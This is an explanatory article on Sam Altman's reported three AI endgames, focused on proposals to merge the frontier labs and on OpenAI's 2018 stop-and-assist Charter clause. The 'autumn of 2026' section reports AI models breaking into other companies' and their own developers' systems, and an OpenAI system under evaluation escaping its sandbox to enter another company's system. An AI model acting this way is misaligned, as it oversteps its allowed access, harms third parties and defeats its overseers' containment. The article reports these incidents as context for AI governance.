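# Merging the leading AI labs: the second of three endgames Sam Altman described to OpenAI staff in October 2026

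## What Altman told OpenAI staff

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told employees about three ways the race to build superintelligence might end. In the second, the largest AI developers would merge or do their research through one shared body, which would supply new models to cooperating countries. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Neither Google nor Anthropic had agreed to merge, according to *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

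The idea mainly concerns three companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes the Gemini models. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, once OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with a group of colleagues at the end of 2020 after disputes over how to build and govern AI safely, and they founded Anthropic the following year. The industry calls such companies frontier labs because they train the most capable models.

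The labs have long said that they aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Altman accepted nearly the same definition in a September 2026 interview with Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), but added that people use the term very differently and that arguing over the exact boundary can hide how capable the models already are. Superintelligence is a further stage beyond AGI, in which AI is far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly stricter definition, which requires AI to substantially surpass humans "in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones.

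Recursive self-improvement is central to Altman's third path. It is the process in which an AI system does the research that produces a better AI system, which then does the same research better still. If that loop runs fast, the first company to start it could gain a permanent lead over its rivals. OpenAI does not say it has reached this point, but it does say it now has an "AI research intern", a goal Altman declared met at the company's developer conference in September (Constantin, 2026, *We now have an AI research intern*).

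### The source of the story

The Information, a subscription-based US technology outlet, first reported the talk on Monday 19 October 2026. Its article, *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, dates the talk to the week before and presents the three paths as proposals the industry had already discussed for developing AI safely, so Altman was at least partly surveying other people's ideas. The reporters, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati, relied on two people with knowledge of the meeting. 虎嗅网 cautions that their report is not a formal OpenAI strategy document.

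Without a subscription, readers can get the details only second hand, and the description of the three paths relies on four retellings. *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, is the plainest and fullest. The 虎嗅网 piece and *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, both mix the report with a good deal of commentary. 新智元 calls the occasion an all-hands meeting. The English account, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), from Pakistan's The News International, is short and in places garbled. The four accounts match in outline but differ on some details that matter, such as how firmly Altman backed the first path.

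### The three paths

The first path is an international inspectorate that would enforce common safety standards on every developer of frontier AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks countries' nuclear facilities. The labs would stay separate and keep competing.

Altman has held this position since at least May 2023, when he published a short essay, "Governance of superintelligence", with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. They argued that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers meet safety standards. Restrictions would begin above some threshold of capability or computing power, and regulators could track chips and energy use to find out who had reached it. 龙 notes that every country that develops frontier models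 would have to take part. 虎嗅网 asks whether inspectors could examine an unreleased model inside a lab, or order a company to delay a release. Altman did not answer either question in his reported remarks.

The second endgame is the Demis plan, in which the major AI companies would in effect merge, or would channel their research through a single organisation, which would then provide new models to the countries that cooperate with it. The name refers to an idea Hassabis put forward about ten years ago for an AI research centre modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European countries founded in 1954 and still run together. His more recent proposals are much more modest. The difference between merging and channelling research through one organisation matters, because companies can share a research body and still have separate owners. Altman does not explain in any of the four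 retellings who would own or lead the body, or what a country would have to do to count as cooperating.

In the third path, the "Eliezer plan", one developer reaches recursive self-improvement first. It then uses the resulting economic power to deprive everyone else of computing power or, in Altman's phrase, to "melt everyone else's GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips labs use to train and run their models.

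Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety theorist whose name Altman borrowed, has not recommended this. His 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" discusses what he called a pivotal act, something the first people to build a powerful AI might do with it to stop anyone else from building one that destroys the world. He used burning all the GPUs to illustrate how much power such an act would take, and wrote in the same essay that he was not advocating it. Another difference, 新智元 points out, is that Yudkowsky imagined nanomachines tracking down the chips, while Altman's version works through money. *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Bensinger and others, proposes "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" as the remedy, which is a task for governments. The label is therefore unfair as a description of what Yudkowsky wants, but it works as shorthand for the danger that one winner shuts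 everyone else out.

### What he favoured, and in whose words

Very little of what has been reported is in Altman's own words. The names of the plans are his, and so is the line about melting GPUs. Of the third path he said, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." 龙 also quotes his reason for mentioning it, "completeness", though that word comes through a Chinese translation. The rest is paraphrase by reporters, who summarised what two people told them, and by other outlets, which summarised those reports.

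Reports paraphrase Altman as leaning towards the inspectorate. 新智元 cites the two sources as saying only that he seemed to favour it. 龙's article says in the body that he was inclined that way, but its opening summary says he explicitly backed it. The News International says he favours "this path" directly after describing the third endgame, and only the rest of the sentence shows that it means international oversight. The more cautious wording is safer to rely on.

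No outlet quotes Altman endorsing or rejecting the Demis plan, the merger path. The News International attributes to him the view that a merger could serve as an alternative to an uncoordinated arms race, but the other three retellings include nothing similar, and the sentence reads like the outlet's own gloss. He reportedly told staff that he wanted humanity to keep control of the technology and the industry to avoid concentrating too much power. He had made the same point publicly in August, when he told the podcaster David Senra that he worried about a handful of companies or people ending up in control of AI (covered in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). That worry counts most obviously against the Eliezer plan, but it also counts to some degree against a merger, because a merged lab would likewise be the only place where anyone could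 build the strongest models.

According to a paraphrase of his remarks, Altman also said that OpenAI needed to decide within the next year which path to push for. He added that the first two paths depend on companies or governments coordinating on a large scale, and that OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors in the meantime. 虎嗅网 treats this as the central contradiction of the talk: everyone wants a speed limit, but nobody will slow down first. This is a real difficulty but not quite a contradiction, because a company can sincerely want a rule that binds all its rivals and still refuse to follow it alone. Slowing down alone would lose it the lead without ending the race. Every other lab can reason the same way, which leaves none of them with much reason to slow down first.

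Altman also complained that the industry had come up with too few workable ways to limit the speed of AI development. The retellings differ on when he said this, with 新智元 placing it in the October meeting and 虎嗅网 on some earlier internal occasion.

Several other claims about the talk come from the people who wrote about it. 新智元 opens by naming OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies that would merge, while the plainer accounts mention only "major" labs. The same outlet reasonably infers from the plan that the merged body would decide when to release a model, which countries get it and when to stop. The supposed dig at Anthropic, however, comes from The Information's sources. Yudkowsky has ties to some of Anthropic's core figures, and some employees heard the name "Eliezer plan" as a veiled criticism of that company. Their reaction is evidence of how the audience took the remark, but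 Altman's intent is unknown, although the summary above 龙's article says he made the insinuation himself.

### The autumn of 2026

Altman spoke after a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into or damaged other companies' systems, and sometimes their own developers'. In some cases, according to 龙, the models "knew" they should not. In the incident Altman discussed with Fortune, an OpenAI system under evaluation escaped its sandbox (the sealed environment for such tests), entered another company's system and returned with an answer. He called it OpenAI's biggest wake-up call, and the company paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. By October OpenAI was working intensively on protections for its next major model, while the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence. Some OpenAI employees privately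 doubted the company's commitment to safety after it fired three safety researchers, saying they had improperly shared information with an outside organisation. The labs were also competing for capital. Citing Reuters, 新智元 reported that Anthropic expected to list its shares in mid-November at a target valuation of $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was hurrying to close a funding round of about $30 billion before then, at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion. Altman had said in late September that he had no timeline for listing OpenAI, though 龙 reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up their preparations.

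### The November proposal

Altman's public proposals since the talk are closer to the first path than to the second. On 30 November 2026 he and Brockman set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first principle is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Those limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second principle is that a lab would have to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

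Altman and Brockman suggest defining the thresholds by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A perplexity of ten means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, and a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the idea the week before and published the company's scores. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity does not measure that, so someone would still have to work out which score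 corresponds to losing that ability.

Their case for shared rules takes up the problem Altman had put to his staff in October. They argue that cautious labs fall behind without such rules, and cite OpenAI's own pause in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped a sandbox, "at a real competitive cost". They do not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a brief comment on the post, Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, dismisses the whole proposal as a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh on the second principle, which would at least put the burden of proof on the lab, but the limits cannot restrain labs until someone sets a number and enforces it.

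The proposal is in line with what Altman told the UN Security Council in September, that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. In it, OpenAI also argues that, from a commercial point of view, competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power", which is hard to reconcile with a merger. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to build it, and that "every frontier lab" should be willing to make the same commitment. They are asking for common rules among separate labs that would each keep their own models, owners and customers.

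## What merging the labs could mean

The Demis plan could mean an outright merger or a shared research body. 虎嗅网 imagines an even looser version, in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic pool only some of their most important research.

Such arrangements differ most clearly in who controls the model weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so the owner of the weights decides who may use it. The arrangements also differ in who employs the researchers, who decides when to release a model, and what the original companies still have to sell.

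### Four forms

In a full merger, two or more companies become one, with one owner and one management. Alphabet did this on a small scale in April 2023, when it combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI lab, to form Google DeepMind. Alphabet already owned both labs, which made that merger far easier than one between OpenAI and Anthropic would be. In a merger that included Google DeepMind, Alphabet would have to either bring in its whole business, including search and advertising, or part with the lab.

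In a joint venture for frontier training, the companies would stay separate but jointly own a business that trains the largest models. General Motors and Toyota had a similar arrangement from 1984 at NUMMI, a joint factory in Fremont, California, which built closely related cars that the two companies sold under rival names. In AI, the shared product would be a base model, the result of the first stage of training. Each company would then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to shape its behaviour, and use it to build products that compete with the others'.

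An international laboratory modelled on CERN is a new organisation that states create by treaty. It has its own staff and budget and answers to a council of its member governments. Companies can lend it people or chips, but they have no vote. Some versions separate the roles of governments and companies less clearly. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, describes a "CERN for AI" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* as a way to pool the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites.

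In a government-led project, one or more governments set up and direct the work, and the existing labs join it, most likely as contractors, so researchers can stay on their companies' payrolls. DuPont joined the Manhattan Project on these terms. It built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for the US government, which owned the site and the plutonium. Unlike a CERN-style laboratory, a government-led project does not need a new international organisation, because governments can direct the work through contracts.

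| Form | Who owns the weights | Who employs the researchers | Who decides on release | What the original companies still sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full merger | The merged company | The merged company | Its management and board | Nothing of their own; the merged company sells everything |
| Joint venture for frontier training | The venture, which licenses them to its parents | The venture for frontier training, the parents for product work | The venture's board for the base model, each parent for its own products | Rival products built on the shared model |
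| International laboratory | The treaty organisation | The organisation, with visitors from companies and universities | The council of member states | Services that use the laboratory's models under licence, and weaker models of their own |
| Government-led project | The governments, unless the contracts leave them with the labs | Mostly the labs | The governments | Whatever the governments allow, probably older or weaker models |

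A real agreement could mix these cases, and Altman's reported description doesn't make clear which one he had in mind. The part about supplying new models to cooperating countries fits a full merger badly, because a company normally sells wherever the law lets it. A body that chooses among countries needs an ongoing arrangement with governments, which suggests an international laboratory or a government-led project, although a merged company could also make such an arrangement, for instance under American export rules.

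### Hassabis's idea of a CERN for AI

Neither 龙 nor 新智元 quotes Hassabis's original CERN proposal. In his statements since 2023, the job he gives the laboratory has changed.

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's summit on AI safety, Hassabis told the Guardian that oversight could start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments (Milmo 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). The next step would be "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety", an international body for safety research. He said an equivalent of the IAEA might also audit AI systems one day. He did not propose that the research body build AGI. He also wanted it to exist alongside an inspectorate, whereas Altman presented the two as separate paths.

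In 2024 Hassabis still thought that a CERN for AI was the best path for the last few years of the AGI project, because it would improve safety, according to a listener's paraphrase in *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a set of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum. At Davos in January 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked him whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. He said, "I think so", and described an "international CERN equivalent for AI" in which the best minds would take the final steps to AGI together. Philosophers, social scientists and economists would help decide what people want from the technology. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter.

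In the same answer, Hassabis said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards. Wright remarked that the offer is therefore easy to make, since nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon.

Altman's version goes further than these statements. Hassabis described scientists working together on the final stage of a research problem, but he did not say that their employers should merge or who would own the finished system.

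### How CERN works, and where the likeness fails

CERN has about 25 member states, almost all European. Each sends two delegates to the CERN Council, usually a government official and a scientist, and has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, though the delegates generally look for consensus. Members pay in proportion to their national income, so Germany contributes about a fifth of the budget but still has one vote. The annual budget is somewhat over a billion Swiss francs. CERN itself employs roughly 2,600 people, while universities and institutes around the world employ the more than 10,000 scientists who use its machines. CERN's founding treaty rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

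The comparison between CERN and an AI laboratory fails most clearly on the duty to publish. If an international AI laboratory published its weights, it would give its strongest model to every country and company, including those that had refused to cooperate, and could never take it back. According to the forum notes, Hassabis called openness almost always a good thing, but made an exception for technology with both good and dangerous uses, including AGI, and described releasing a model openly as "a one-way door". A CERN for AI would therefore have to keep its main product secret. Its members would pay for access to a model, which the laboratory could withdraw, whereas CERN's members pay for knowledge that everyone gets. The ban on military work would also be hard to keep, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to an army whatever its makers intended.

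CERN's founders also had no existing businesses to absorb, so nobody had to give up a product or a shareholder's claim. They pooled money for accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. 新智元 contrasts CERN's members, who built a collider together, with Altman's plan, which would have companies in the middle of a fight combine the research itself. 虎嗅网 argues that each lab's models, data, funding and government relationships are tied to its own business, and that a merger would only move the struggle for power from the market into the new institution. The struggle does seem likely to continue there, but the move could still matter for safety if the people inside were no longer racing to release first.

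CERN has also never needed a monopoly. It competed for decades with Fermilab, the American accelerator laboratory near Chicago, and the competition did no harm. But merging the AI labs is meant to end a race, and one strong lab outside the merger could restart it.

CERN also costs far less than the largest AI projects. The Stargate joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank planned to invest $100 billion in American data centres, according to *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint for a European laboratory by the think tank CFG. That sum could run CERN for about half a century. CFG argues for its laboratory on the grounds that European hospitals and manufacturers need trustworthy systems built in Europe. If such a laboratory trained frontier models, it would compete with the American companies, so someone who calls for a CERN for AI does not necessarily want existing labs to merge.

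### A project for existing labs to join

OpenAI's leaders raised the idea of a common project well before the October talk, as 新智元 points out. "Governance of superintelligence", a May 2023 post by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, called for some coordination among the leading developers and suggested two ways to get it. Major governments could "set up a project that many current efforts become part of", or the developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, with a new international organisation to back this up. The annual limit would be a pacing agreement that leaves the labs separate. The project would be a merger of sorts, but the three men gave it only half a sentence and did not say who would own its models or whether a lab could refuse to join.

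Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much stricter design later that year in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Member states would collectively support a single consortium to develop advanced AI, share its benefits, and enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI development outside it. Companies could still make narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. The ban would cover outside labs, which a CERN-style body would leave alone, but it is also by far the hardest part to achieve. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether it is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it.

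In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought propose a commercial precedent for a joint AGI project: Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. They argue that a physics laboratory or a weapons programme is an incomplete guide to how such a project should work, because people will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

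Governments founded Intelsat by agreement in 1964, and each government or the telecommunications operator it named invested in it. The American investor was Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised two years earlier. The investors owned the satellites jointly and voted in proportion to their stakes. Comsat started with about 61 percent and also managed the system. National operators bought capacity from Intelsat and used it to sell telephone and television links to their own customers. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped any one investor's share of the vote at 40 percent. Under these agreements, members were also to avoid doing the common system significant economic harm with satellites of their own. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

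An AI consortium like this would own the model weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could hold stakes in it alongside investors from other countries, and each could sell services that run on the shared models. In practice, it would be a joint venture under a treaty. Weighted voting would suit the United States better than CERN's rule of one vote per country, because smaller contributors could not simply outvote the country that supplies most of the technology. It would also make the consortium less attractive to other countries. Intelsat's other members accepted American dominance at the start, then spent years negotiating it down.

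The satellite comparison also explains access better than the CERN one does. Intelsat could lease out capacity without giving away a satellite, and a lab can likewise sell use of a model over the internet while keeping the weights. But a thief can copy weights, which isn't possible with a satellite in orbit. More worryingly, the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971. A second satellite network did little harm, but a rival organisation in frontier AI would mean a race between two blocs.

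### Arrangements that leave the labs separate

Hassabis's latest proposal, in an essay of 14 July 2026, is for an American standards body for frontier AI, which would not merge the labs. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, explains that the industry pays for FINRA, while the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

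In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the body set benchmarks and count any organisation whose model passes certain thresholds on them as a frontier lab. Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, to be tested for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had been shown to work, developers could deploy a model in the US market only if it passed them. The rules could cover models from any country, open or closed, but would exempt weaker models from startups and universities. Industry would provide most of the money, but independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. Hassabis wanted the body to start work within "months", ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis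 calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The essay comes closer to his older idea in one clause, which suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the situation became serious enough. Even then, each lab would keep its own weights, staff and products.

The companies have since taken up a version of this idea. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body and credited Hassabis with the idea, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the three companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting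 safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. 龙 adds that it would support independent assessors who work inside the labs. The companies still disagree about whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to others. 虎嗅网 asks who would give outside testers the money, computing power and access they need.

Unlike the body Hassabis proposed, the planned authority would have no government oversight. Stan writes that the labs wanted federal supervision at first, but a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, but nobody has yet set out what the Standards Authority could do to a lab that broke its rules.

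The main difference between the authority and an inspectorate such as Altman's first path is that governments would create the inspectorate and give it the power to enforce its rules. A pacing agreement limits the speed of AI development, regardless of who checks compliance. Altman and Brockman's November thresholds, which Constantin described as limits for labs to agree on, are a current example. Earlier in 2026, Altman and Pachocki had asked for an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Anthropic has promised that by 15 January 2027 it will offer a policy framework on the pace of AI development or explain why it will not, 虎嗅网 reports.

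An inspectorate, a pacing agreement and the Standards Authority all leave each company with its own weights, researchers and products. At most, they let someone else delay or forbid the training or release of a model. A merger in any of the four forms would also change who makes the models.

### Labs that share a training cluster

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic jointly owned a large data centre and trained their models there, but kept selling ChatGPT and Claude as competing products. Whether they had merged anything important would depend on what they ran on the chips.

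If each company still trained its own model, they would share only data centres and electricity costs. Each would keep its own weights and decide when to release its models. The race might speed up, because the companies would save money. Similar arrangements already exist. Anthropic trains models on chips it rents from Google, a direct rival, and OpenAI develops its own models using data centres from Stargate, a joint venture.

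If the two companies trained one base model together on the cluster, they would have a joint venture for frontier training, even if they kept the same hardware and still sold rival products. They would own the weights jointly, and neither could start the venture's next big training run without the other. How much this would slow the race depends on how much of a model's ability comes from the base model. Labs now do a lot of training after the base model is finished, including reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. If either parent could make the shared model far more capable on its own, the two would still have reason to race. A joint venture meant to end the race would therefore have to cover all large-scale training and leave its parents only the lighter work of turning models into products.

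In an intermediate case, each company might train its own model on a joint cluster, the only one large enough for frontier work, with a joint committee allotting the chips. The committee could delay or refuse a training run. Because the companies would still own separate models, this would be a pacing agreement, but it would be stronger than a written promise because a company could not exceed its limit without the chips. It would work only while neither company could find comparable computing power elsewhere.

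## OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing and start assisting

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed itself to a different endgame from the three Altman described to staff in 2026. If a rival that took safety seriously was about to build AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. Two labs would then work on one project, as in the Demis plan, but OpenAI would give up its own attempt without first bargaining for a share of the result.

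### The conditions

In the Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". The company would work out the details "in case-by-case agreements", and it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a rival qualifies. That leaves the decision with OpenAI, and ultimately with the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics in October 2026, counts nine of the Foundation's eleven directors as also sitting on the company's own board. Those nine would not be neutral, because they help run the business that would lose if a rival qualified.

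"Value-aligned" presumably means that the other project shares OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Almost every lab claims a similar mission, so the condition excludes few of them based on their stated goals. OpenAI could still use it to reject a military programme, or a company that it suspected of wanting AGI for itself. It could also reject such a company under another part of the Charter, where it promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

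"Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, and a lab with that attitude can employ excellent safety researchers, test its models for months and still build something it cannot control. OpenAI could insist on evidence from outside testers before it agreed to help, but the wording of the promise doesn't require any.

Judging whether a project "comes close" to AGI requires a forecast. The example trigger expresses that forecast as a probability but doesn't define "success". Suppose forecasters put the chance that someone builds AGI within two years at 80 percent, and think three labs are equally likely to get there first. Each lab then has about a 27 percent chance of being first. If success means being first, no lab meets the trigger's better-than-even threshold, even though AGI will probably be built within two years. If success only means building AGI in that time, all three labs, including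 OpenAI, might meet it at once.

"Before we do" is also ambiguous. It could mean that OpenAI must assist another lab only if that lab gets close to AGI while OpenAI is still far off, in which case two labs advancing side by side would never trigger the promise. It could also mean that OpenAI must assist any lab that will probably finish first, so a one-month lead would be enough.

"Assisting" could mean anything from lending a few safety researchers and sharing test results to handing over OpenAI's chips, staff and model weights. It is also unclear whether "stop competing" means closing ChatGPT or only giving up the attempt to build AGI. The rival might refuse the help, and OpenAI did not say what it would do if two rivals qualified at the same time.

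### From the Charter to the Microsoft deal

OpenAI first published the Charter in April 2018. Willison, a software developer who has tracked the company's statements about AGI, found the text unchanged since at least March 2019. The company said it made the promise because it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". When two labs are almost level, each month that one spends on testing may let the other get ahead. If the lab behind drops out, the leading lab can test without that risk.

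OpenAI also had little to lose by making the promise in 2018. It was a nonprofit research lab with no product to protect, and in the same document it said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build AGI safely. Brockman once said similarly that the goal "isn't to be the ones to build it". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted his remark when it urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring.

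Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, wrote most of the Charter, according to TIME. He was still at OpenAI in 2019, when Microsoft was preparing to invest in the company. The New Yorker reported, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, that Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to preserve this clause, and that Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was about to close, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger.

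The story comes at least partly from Amodei's notes, as Tech Brew points out, and Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors. Notes are still better evidence than memories. The Charter is vague about how far the assistance would go, but in his notes Amodei called the clause "merge and assist", so at least one of the people who shaped the promise thought it could include a merger.

OpenAI kept the wording that Amodei had asked for, but the veto let Microsoft, an outside investor, block the fullest kind of help OpenAI could give a rival. OpenAI could still have abandoned its own AGI work or sent researchers to the rival without Microsoft's approval.

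In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the clause more mildly, as one about helping other organisations "to advance safety instead of racing with them". A company can help others to advance safety by publishing research, whereas the Charter commits OpenAI to assisting the rival project itself. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause alongside the cap on investors' returns, as two parts of a structure meant to keep OpenAI's incentives sound. OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring.

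OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft also contained an AGI clause, which is easy to confuse with the Charter's but never obliged OpenAI to help a competitor. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them, so the arrival of AGI would have changed Microsoft's rights. Willison writes that the clause appeared to end in April 2026.

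### The argument that the trigger had been met

*Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, an essay from March 2026, argued that OpenAI should already have stopped competing. According to daily.dev's summary, the essay reasoned that Altman's predictions had moved AGI to roughly two years away, within the Charter's two-year window, and that public leaderboards showed OpenAI's GPT models behind those of Anthropic and Google. It concluded that OpenAI technically met its own condition for surrender.

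The essay shows clearly how far OpenAI had moved from its founding ideals, which seems to have been much of its purpose. It applies the clause less convincingly. Leaderboards compare the current performance of released models, and a lab can top one without having an even chance of building AGI. Altman's predictions were about when AGI would arrive, and he could predict that it was two years away without giving any particular competitor better-than-even odds of building it.

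### "Our principles" and the status of the Charter

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of the five principles that guide its work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to stop competing is not among them. Euronews (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

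The closest replacement is a sentence under the principle of resilience. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI would then pause alongside the others and resume its work, whereas the Charter would have it stop competing and help someone else finish.

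Altman's reason for preferring this was not only commercial. He writes that future power can either belong to a handful of companies that control superintelligence or be decentralised among people, and that the second is much better. In a blog post earlier that month, quoted by Euronews, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the answer was "for no one to have the ring". A promise to assist the leading project fits badly with that view, even if the project is careful.

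Euronews nevertheless goes further than the document. Altman does not write that the principles replace the Charter or that OpenAI has withdrawn the clause. In the same post, he promises that the company will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". If the clause is gone, OpenAI dropped one of its best-known commitments without the explanation he promised.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, two months later, with the clause intact. Earlier that month, OpenAI (2026) had stated in its public policy agenda that its work "is guided by five core principles", meaning the April list. OpenAI therefore had two statements of principle on its site, and only the older one included the promise. Former and current staff told the New Yorker that the Charter no longer guided the company's behaviour, according to Tech Brew's summary.

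### A published promise and an enforceable duty

The Charter alone probably gives nobody a legal right to enforce OpenAI's promise. No other lab signed the Charter or gave OpenAI anything in return. It also leaves the important terms to later agreements, and courts are generally reluctant to enforce an agreement to agree. Even if Anthropic proved that it was close to AGI, it could not expect a court to order OpenAI to help.

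State attorneys general are in a stronger position, because they supervise charities on the public's behalf. Before October 2025 they could also point to the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company, which put the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit.

The restructuring turned that company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) to avoid an objection from the state. In the memorandum's fourth paragraph, OpenAI agrees that the PBC will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

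OpenAI must therefore keep publishing the Charter, and the state can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco if it does not. Neither party can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. Whether OpenAI must also follow the Charter is much less certain. The state's lawyers could argue that the company told them it would use these principles, and that the Attorney General relied on that. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that in that sentence the company agreed only to publish a document.

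The memorandum also identifies the Charter by its web address, leaving it unclear whether OpenAI may edit the page. The company must give 21 days' notice before its nonprofit consents to certain changes to the "PBC Delaware charter", which is the corporation's certificate of incorporation. That requirement does not cover the 2018 Charter, which is a separate document.

80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the write-up of an interview with Tyler Whitmer about the restructuring, says the stop-and-assist commitment "remains binding", but the text of the California memorandum does not support so strong a claim. A more promising legal argument relies on OpenAI's mission. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If they treated standing aside as a safety question, they could not refuse merely because it would lower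 the value of the shares. They could still decide that OpenAI was the best lab to fulfil the mission, and a court would find that judgement hard to overturn. Not For Private Gain's *November update* makes a similar point about the whole settlement, saying that OpenAI's implementation of it may matter more than the legal outcome.

### How the clause differs from a merger

| | Stop-and-assist clause | Merger of the labs |
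|---|---|---|
| Who makes the commitment | OpenAI alone | Every lab that joins |
| When it applies | When a rival meets the conditions | Whenever the parties reach a deal |
| Who leads afterwards | The rival | Whoever the parties choose |
| What happens to ownership | Nothing, unless a later agreement transfers something | Owners exchange what they have for a stake in the merged company or shared body |
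| What other labs must do | Nothing | Nothing, unless they join or governments restrain them |
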